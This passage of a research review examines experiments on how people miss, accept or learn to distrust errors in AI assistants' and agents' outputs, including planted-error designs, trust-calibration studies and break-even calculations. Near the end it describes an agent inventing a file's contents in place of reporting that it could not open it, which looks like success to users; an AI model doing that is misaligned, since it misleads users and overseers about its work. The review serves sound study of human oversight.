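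Yazan and colleagues' result raises a different problem, which is that people who always or never check answers aren't weighing the stakes of each one. But the questions in a single experiment may be so similar that it makes sense to treat them all the same way.

HAT-Lab's researchers also argue that people recognise when tasks are risky but fail to act on that. Participants rated manipulation of the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of that task's runs. However, they gave these ratings after the tasks, so the ratings don't show that people had the risk in mind while working. Across the nine scenarios, people noticed manipulations more often when they rated them as more serious, which is closer to what selective checking predicts. But noticing a manipulation could also have made it seem more serious.

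The programming experiment supports the presentation view most, but only indirectly. Participants saw that the code had passed its checks, but they were not given a list of what the checks left out. A line such as "These checks do not test refunds" would have shown them where to look, and most people who found the right evidence went on to recognise the error. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such a display, however. In HAT-Lab, people reported nothing odd in three quarters of the runs with the interrupting alert, so getting people's attention is not enough by itself.

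### An experiment that could separate the views

Neither experiment varied the stakes or came close to the conditions in which people use a good agent, where errors are rare and the results matter to them. A better test would run for several weeks in ordinary jobs. Each person might complete 60 tasks with an agent, and researchers would plant silent errors in three of them. Researchers could use the other 57 to measure how often people doubt correct work. They wouldn't ask anyone about errors until the end.

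They would randomly assign people to four groups, combining low or high stakes with either an ordinary report or one that names what the agent has not tested. They would also record every check and classify it by whether it could have revealed the error, because a simple count of missed errors does not distinguish a person who never looked from one who looked in the wrong place.

If people in all four groups missed most of the errors, acceptance by default would be the best explanation. If higher stakes led people to do more checks that could reveal an error, selective checking would be the best explanation. A large improvement from the fuller report, even when stakes are low, would support the presentation view. Given the programming results, it also seems quite likely that higher stakes would mostly add checks that can't reveal an error, and that only the fuller report would help people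 find the errors.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Reliably distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 planted errors per group, or about 130 people with three errors each. The number needed would be higher in practice, because some people are consistently better at finding errors than others. By comparison, the programming experiment had 71 silent errors in total. An employer would also have to let researchers plant errors in real work and correct the missed ones before they did any harm, which may be harder to arrange than finding 520 participants.

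## Do false outputs make people's decisions worse?

When an AI gives people a wrong answer, they usually do worse than they would have without it. In the clearest experiments, wrong advice cut the share of correct answers by a third to two thirds. But the same people tend to do better when the AI is right, so an AI that is sometimes wrong can still leave them better off overall, depending on how often it is wrong and how much harm the missed errors do. Most of this evidence comes from people answering questions with a chatbot's advice, since few researchers have measured the decisions people make after reading an agent's report.

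### When the AI is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let participants decline to answer. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In Experiment 4, the model's answer appeared automatically.

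| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
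| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The drop in "I don't know" responses is weak evidence of harm on its own. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, people lose nothing by copying a suggestion that may turn out to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues also counted hedged guesses such as "green?" as answers.

The drop in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments without money at stake, is more serious. If the AI had only supplied answers where people would otherwise have written "I don't know", accuracy could not have fallen, so some people who would have been right alone must have given a wrong answer instead. People were also much more confident with the AI, averaging 75.9 on a 100-point scale in Experiment 2, compared with 29.6 without it.

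Where money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Experiment 3, participants without the AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, which works out at a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents, which is large relative to the £0.30 they earned for taking part.

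The incentives did change people's behaviour. In the same experiment, participants consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. People with an AI could still decline when they had a reason to, but they did so far less often than people without one.

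These experiments measure how readily people follow wrong advice, not whether using AI helps or hurts them overall. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would make something up. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. If people had copied one of those models just as readily, their scores might have gone up.

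Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was bad. That seems too strong. Participants didn't know the advice was bad, and many had probably used assistants that answer most factual questions correctly. Copying the advice can be a reasonable policy for someone with that experience, even though it works badly on questions chosen to make it fail.

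### When the AI is right about half the time

Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI was right, so we can compare how much its correct answers helped people with how much its wrong answers hurt them. Their participants solved seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

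In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than people without the chatbot (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

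Because wrong advice was assigned to puzzles at random, the results can be averaged to estimate how people would do at any chatbot error rate. If the chatbot were right half the time, people with access to it would solve about 51% of the puzzles, more than they solve alone. They would do as well as people working alone if it were right about 36% of the time. This figure is low because people working alone got most of the puzzles wrong, so bad advice had fewer correct answers to spoil than good advice had mistakes to fix.

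In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6%. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, good advice seems to help people in a hurry a lot, and they seem to have little protection against bad advice.

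The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback help. Half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

| | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
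| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Chatbot accuracy needed to break even | 31% | 53% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender, and the rejection rates support this conclusion. But people's unaided performance improved even more, so wrong advice reduced the motivated group's accuracy more than the control group's. With a chatbot that was right half the time, the motivated group would have done about as well as it did without one. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the 64.2% accuracy without it is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which could have taught people to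 distrust later advice.

In the film experiments, by contrast, money reduced the loss from having the AI, from 17 points to 11 in Experiment 3 and from 20 to 13 in Experiment 4. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Trying harder helps people solve puzzles but doesn't help them remember the colour of a football shirt, so incentives hardly changed how film participants did without the AI. Bad advice may therefore most harm people who would have done the task well themselves if they had tried.

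### How an average can hide lost corrections

An AI's help can change people's decisions a great deal while leaving their overall accuracy almost the same. Let *A* be the share of questions that the model gets right, *q*₁ people's accuracy on those questions and *q*₀ their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Then

overall accuracy = *A* × *q*₁ + (1 − *A*) × *q*₀

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions included checking facts, spotting deception by AI systems and deciding whether an agent's plan was safe. Three people judged each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

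For one kind of help, a Claude Sonnet model suggested three possible answers with a short reason for each. The suggestions appeared in random order, and people could not see which one the model preferred. Answering alone, the model was right on 65.3% of the questions. The committees' results were:

Without help: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%

With help: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

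Committees with the model's help agreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. For every 1,000 questions, they answered about 48 more correctly where the model was right and about 56 fewer correctly where it was wrong, so the help made almost no difference to the total.

With these rates held fixed, help adds 7.3 × *A* percentage points and takes away 16.1 × (1 − *A*). The two are equal when *A* = 16.1 ÷ 23.4, or about 69%. Above that, help raises the average, even though people still correct fewer of the model's errors than they would alone:

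| Model accuracy | Committee accuracy, without help → with help | Model errors corrected per 1,000 questions, without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.5% → 52.1% | 184 → 103 |
| 65.3% (observed) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 127 → 71 |
| 80% | 68.3% → 70.9% | 73 → 41 |
| 95% | 74.2% → 80.4% | 18 → 10 |

Only the 65.3% row comes from the data. In reality, the rates would change with the model, because the errors a better model still made would probably be harder for people to spot.

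If the model were right 95% of the time, its help would raise the committee's accuracy by six points on average but make the committee worse at catching the model's errors. Catching those errors would be the committee's main use, because a model that accurate would leave little reason to ask the committee for its own answer. The average gain alone therefore wouldn't show that the help was a success.

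In the other kind of help, a Gemini model split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, which people could edit. People's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell by a similar amount, from 36.2% to 21.8%, but their accuracy on those it got right rose by 11.5 points, and their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the model's help may not have caused all of the difference. They also classified each question by an answer the model gave separately, which may not have matched the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. The results also describe committees of three rather than individuals, and a vote can cancel out mistakes that people make independently but not mistakes they all take from the same advice.

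The totals also combine very different tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but the suggested answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The task closest to supervising an agent was judging whether a plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the suggested answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. With help, they also got better at recognising safe plans, so they became more likely to approve a plan whether or not it was safe.

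In the suggested-answers condition, the suggestions often included the correct answer. On a set of questions about deception, when the model's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time. They never saw the model's ranking, so they can't have been deferring to it. The wrong answer that the model preferred may also have been more convincing to people.

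AI help doesn't always lead people to correct fewer of the model's errors, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right. The 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant, so people hadn't become reliably better at catching errors. They were also seldom right without help, so there were few corrections for the help to prevent.

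### When people research the answer themselves

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people drop a wrong AI answer once they research the question themselves. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

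GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. On those 12, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after their research. One participant wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and took this as a sign that the AI was right.

A person can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 81%. But people who find a contradiction should lose all confidence in the answer, so the average confidence of everyone who researches a wrong answer should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment, average confidence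 rose, which suggests that participants missed contradictions, dismissed them or gave too much weight to finding none. Online sources on those 12 questions may also have tended to mislead people, since the model had got them wrong too.

Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research, and it helped somewhat. Participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and on average they gave the correct answer a higher probability after their research. But their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% in a group that also received research questions written by GPT-4. Accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking it would have given an accuracy of 75%.

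Questioning the model didn't help either. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chatted freely with a language model about similar questions. Those who received no other help got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. So people can do worse by discussing a question with a model than by accepting its answer, even if they do better than they would without AI.

More hopefully, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, however, they found that on factual questions people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and that correct answers followed shorter conversations than wrong ones. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain part of this. But the pattern also fits people answering what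 they know and leaving the rest to the model. That strategy raises average accuracy without catching the model's errors on things the person doesn't know, and it helps less as models come to know more than their users.

### Buying, travelling and choosing medicines

Much less is known about false advice in everyday consumer decisions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to companies' chatbots, medical assistants and similar services, but ran no experiment of their own. They found few direct studies of how people in real settings treat hallucinated advice from such services. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured whether people doubted the advice or tried to check it.

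Two studies in the review compared AI advice with what people would otherwise use. Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to choose between cars using either an ordinary search engine or an LLM-based one that sometimes gave incorrect product information. The LLM users reported being more satisfied with the experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. The LLMs did better alone and were often right, but people assisted by one did no better or worse than people using their ordinary resources.

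False medical claims can also affect how people explain a decision. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants chose a medication after reading standard information about it and an AI reply containing hallucinations of varying severity. In the first experiment, with 295 people, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a risk and how much weight they gave to a drug's speed and duration. Stronger hallucinations also made participants more confused about where a claim had come from, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism. In the second experiment, 242 people explained their decision aloud. Those who had read stronger hallucinations used more of the false content in their reasoning and relied less on the standard information.

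Believing a false reason is a different problem from copying a wrong answer. A patient might choose a suitable drug for a false reason, and a study that scored only the choice would record no harm. The false reason could still affect a later decision, such as whether to combine the drug with another. However, the effects were more limited when participants later passed the information on or reflected on it, so the false claims don't seem to have affected everything that followed.

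Visible consequences make consumers more cautious. In the travel studies by Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), people's intention to follow an AI's recommendation fell further when a hallucination came with bad consequences. But travellers usually see the consequences after they have booked, and the studies measured intentions in a survey rather than actual bookings.

Advice can influence a purchase without containing an invented fact. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* describes research in which LLM summaries of product reviews changed the reviews' sentiment in 26.5% of cases. The summaries tended to be more positive than the originals, and this affected what users did. Users may not have ended up with worse products, because somebody can be misled into buying something and still be happy with it.

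### Searching together with an agent

Two people sharing an agent might catch errors that one would miss, or one might assume that the other has checked. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 40 pairs of students research four topics, including childhood autism and air pollution. On each topic, a pair used one of four tools: Google, a plugin that returned search results in their group chat, an agent that answered from its training data alone, or an agent that searched the web and cited its sources. The pairs had 20 minutes to search and talk, and then each student had 10 minutes to write a report of at least 500 words.

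The agents made the work feel less demanding to students and helped them collaborate. The agent without web access produced the broadest gains in collaboration, although it could not show sources for its answers. Students inspected less of the evidence themselves when they used the agent that searched the web. Their reports contained more of their own wording when they used agents, but had richer content when they used Google or the plugin.

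Gong and colleagues show that agents change how pairs look for evidence, which could make errors harder to catch, but the study doesn't measure whether pairs accepted more falsehoods. The tasks had no single correct answer, so decisions couldn't be scored as right or wrong. The ratings of report quality don't measure accuracy either, since a rich report can still contain false claims. Researchers could test whether pairs accept more falsehoods by planting a few false claims in the agent's answers and counting how many reached both reports.

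### How often the AI has to be right

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, and people's decisions are rarely like that. Suppose the AI's help adds *g* percentage points to people's accuracy when it is right and removes *h* points when it is wrong. Suppose also that a correct decision lost to bad advice costs *k* times as much as a correct decision gained is worth. People then break even when the AI's accuracy is

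*A* = *k* × *h* ÷ (*k* × *h* + *g*)

| | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when it is wrong | Break-even accuracy, *k* = 1 | Break-even accuracy, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25.2 points | 14.3 points | 36% | 85% |
| Shaw and Nave, with incentives and feedback | 16.8 points | 18.7 points | 53% | 92% |
| Shi and colleagues, suggested answers | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 69% | 96% |
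| Shi and colleagues, smaller questions | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 56% | 93% |

An AI that is right 90% of the time would leave people better off in all four cases if every mistake were equally harmful. If missed errors were ten times as harmful, it would leave them worse off in three of the four. These figures apply to particular questions and displays, and they leave out the time an AI saves, which may be most of an agent's benefit. They also don't correspond directly to agents' error rates, because a false claim in a report doesn't always change what the user decides.

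People who act on misleading advice don't always bear the loss. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. Such rulings can shift a loss from the customer to the company, but only if the customer discovers the error and pursues a claim.

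Whether people accept AI answers by default or check them selectively, their decisions should improve when the AI is right and get worse when it is wrong, so that pattern doesn't show which account is right. In the incentive experiments, people consulted the AI less and rejected more bad advice when accuracy was rewarded, which supports selective checking. But in the film experiments, most of the loss remained even though participants could decline to answer without penalty or effort. Selective checking can explain this only if participants greatly overestimated the AI's accuracy. Fluent, confident answers are a plausible cause of that mistake, so the two accounts may describe the same behaviour.

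If people do overestimate the AI's accuracy, telling them the true figure should help, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on telling true statements from lies, people with a poor AI adviser did worse than on their own. When they learned how accurate the adviser was, their performance recovered. People with a good adviser improved whether or not they had this information. A single accuracy figure may be of limited use for an agent, though, because the same agent can be reliable at finding opening hours and unreliable at working out which Saturday the user meant.

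## Do people learn which agents to distrust?

People learn to distrust an unreliable assistant if they see the right answer immediately after each piece of advice. Otherwise they seem to learn very little. In one experiment that gave no such feedback, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right four times. This is a problem for the selective-checking view, which depends on people adjusting their trust to an agent's record.

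### Four experiments on an assistant's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured whether people learn to distrust an adviser that gives wrong answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message and answered those again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

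| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback on the true answer | Switched after 4 of 4 right | Switched after 2 of 4 right | Switched after 0 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (386 people online) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
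| | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, so people were easy to persuade. Feedback made the adviser's record matter, but 61% still switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen get all four earlier questions wrong. Because each question had only two possible answers, it makes sense to pick the other answer when an adviser is always wrong. Those participants rated their willingness to follow the adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

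In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and changed the last question to the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. The 67% in the table is the share of people who received feedback and had a good adviser, then gave up their correct answer because of that adviser's perfect record. Among people who had the same adviser but no feedback, only 38% gave up their correct answer. Feedback helped people resist the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a rare mistake by the good one.

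The 67% who followed the adviser acted reasonably, even though its advice turned out to be wrong. Feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right on all four. The selective-checking view predicts this behavior, and it means that people who respond sensibly to a reliable agent's record will miss its occasional errors.

About half the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and only saw a message stating "the correct answer". Far fewer of them switched (17%, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation), but the adviser's record again made a difference only when participants got feedback. People may learn how far to trust an assistant in much the same way as they would for any other signal.

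In Experiment 4, some participants advised others. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them who was advising them, and those with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was an AI, so the difference doesn't show that people prefer advice from machines as such. The model's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to defend answers on subjects they knew little about.

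The model had this advantage from the first question, before people had seen any of its answers marked right or wrong. When people disagreed with it on that question, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. The rate was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, but it fell to 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it.

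These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary agent's report, because the model was trying to persuade people and participants earned nothing extra for a right answer. But participants had all answered on their own first, which may have made them less willing to defer.

### Rejecting a claim without doubting its source

Participants without feedback often rejected false answers but didn't come to distrust the adviser that gave them. During the first four questions of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But on the fifth question, people with the unreliable adviser followed it about as readily as others followed the reliable one.

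Some participants had probably noticed a difference between the advisers. In Experiment 2, participants judged that the reliable adviser was wrong less often than the unreliable one (3.0 versus 4.0 out of 7), but they switched to both advisers' answers equally often.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That explanation seems right, and people's reluctance to blame the adviser was partly justified, because an unresolved disagreement is evidence against both parties. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In the museum errand, the user might reject the agent's ticket price because it seems too high, without checking it, and still believe the opening time on the next line.

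### How an unreliable agent keeps a good reputation

A silent error gives the user no feedback. If an agent is wrong at rate *e*, and the user discovers a share *v* of its errors, the error rate she experiences is

apparent error rate = *e* × *v*

Suppose someone uses two agents. The first gets 10% of its reports wrong, but its errors are so plausible that she discovers only one in ten. The second gets 2% wrong, and she discovers every error because each one stops the task. After 100 reports from each, she will have found about one mistake by the first agent and two by the second. If she judges the agents by the mistakes she has found, she will prefer the first, even though it is wrong five times as often.

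A run of apparent successes also reduces her checking. Suppose she estimates the chance that the next report is wrong with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases:

*p* = (errors discovered + 1) ÷ (reports received + 2)

A missed error costs her $500, and a $10 check finds 40% of errors, so checking is worth the money only while *p*, her estimate of the chance that a report is wrong, is above 5%. After 18 reports without finding an error, *p* has fallen to 1/20, or 5%, and she stops checking. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, she has a 4% chance of finding an error in each report, and the chance of finding none in 18 reports is 0.96¹⁸, or 48%. Nearly half of the people who followed this rule would stop checking an agent they should keep checking. After that, only errors that came to light without a check could change their minds.

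She wrongly counts every report that passed her check as correct. If she allowed for the 60% of errors that her checks miss, she would keep checking longer. Real users may stop sooner, since people in the programming experiment seemed to stay alert only briefly after a visible failure.

Studies that observed people for longer loosely fit this pattern. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. Their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. The use of AI on difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they don't show that anyone accepted more errors.

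### When people see only the outcome

Outside experiments, people are rarely told whether the advice they received was correct. They see the outcome, which depends on chance as well as on the advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from that kind of evidence. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

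They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' own decisions had made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, simply because more of them got the drug. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. An agent's recommendations can mislead people in the same way. A hiring manager who interviews only the candidates an agent recommends won't find out that it wrongly rejected good ones.

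That explanation doesn't cover the second experiment, in which 118 physicians tested a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of both "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" patients recovered, with or without the drug. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and at that rate about 13 of them would have recovered.

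Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been sensible to follow the label, because the disease was unfamiliar and they might have assumed that somebody had validated the system. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings of the drug, because they had just seen its results.

Even direct feedback doesn't always affect trust in the same way. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, judged an AI's recommendations on 21 cases and got feedback after each one. Their trust fell over one series of cases and stayed fairly stable over the other. Before they saw any feedback, they also trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, so they could sense some errors without it.

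### Teachers and a harsh grade

People can also trust an agent because of a reputation it hasn't earned with them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher graded one piece of student work, which came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of the work's five parts right or wrong. Teachers could easily work out the fair grade from the checklist. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI.

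When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if it came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, their headline figure. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%.

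Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one author's university, describes the teachers as less likely to correct the AI. But the experiment mainly measured the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who changed the grade. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have meant an error of three points, so teachers removed roughly half of the error whoever had supposedly made it, though the label had a real but modest effect on how much they removed.

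The label made no significant difference for lenient grades. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis also found that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

The teachers didn't think highly of AI, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Rigissa Megalokonomou told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is shaky, because their paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader, even when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the grades may have influenced the ratings.

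Each teacher graded only once and never learned whether the grade was fair, so the experiment can't show whether teachers would have become more careful with practice. Bad experiences might make people distrust AI in general, but the experiment shows that such distrust won't necessarily make them correct its mistakes.

### When people do turn against a machine

Research before ChatGPT found that people were too quick to abandon algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the student's true result after each one. Participants then chose whether to base their pay on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Those who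 had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Newer experiments also find that visible errors reduce reliance, though sometimes only a little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

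Under the bidding rules, the best bid is what a person expects to win, so someone who expected the tool to perform as before would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants undervalued the best tool the most. They would have had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their ability to do so. Still, they saw exactly how often the tool had failed, and their bids fell by only 6 cents when its record justified a fall of 20.

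Trust ratings can change more sharply. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in their trust. An explanation afterwards restored that trust, and in some cases raised it above its starting level. But a fluent explanation can restore a user's trust without making the next error any less likely.

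In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions. If the system was badly calibrated on one type of question, people lost trust in it for that type. So people can learn that an agent is good at some tasks and bad at others, provided they see where it fails.

Surveys about hallucinations are more mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% a lot. Some in the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, about 18% of reactions to a hallucination expressed distrust, 20% made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance, and 15% mentioned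 using it differently. *The guarded engagement loop* argues that people often keep using language models but change how they use them, whereas older accounts of algorithm aversion expected people to stop.

These findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues, because people in the aversion experiments saw the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every prediction. When Jones and colleagues did something similar, people also turned against the bad adviser. When nobody revealed the answers, people had no visible errors to react to. Agents therefore seem to lose trust mainly when people can see their errors.

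This may put honest agents at a disadvantage. A user sees a failure when an agent reports that it couldn't open a file, but she sees a finished task if it invents the contents instead. Developers who track only ratings and complaints could then favour the agent that invents things.

### What longer studies would need to show

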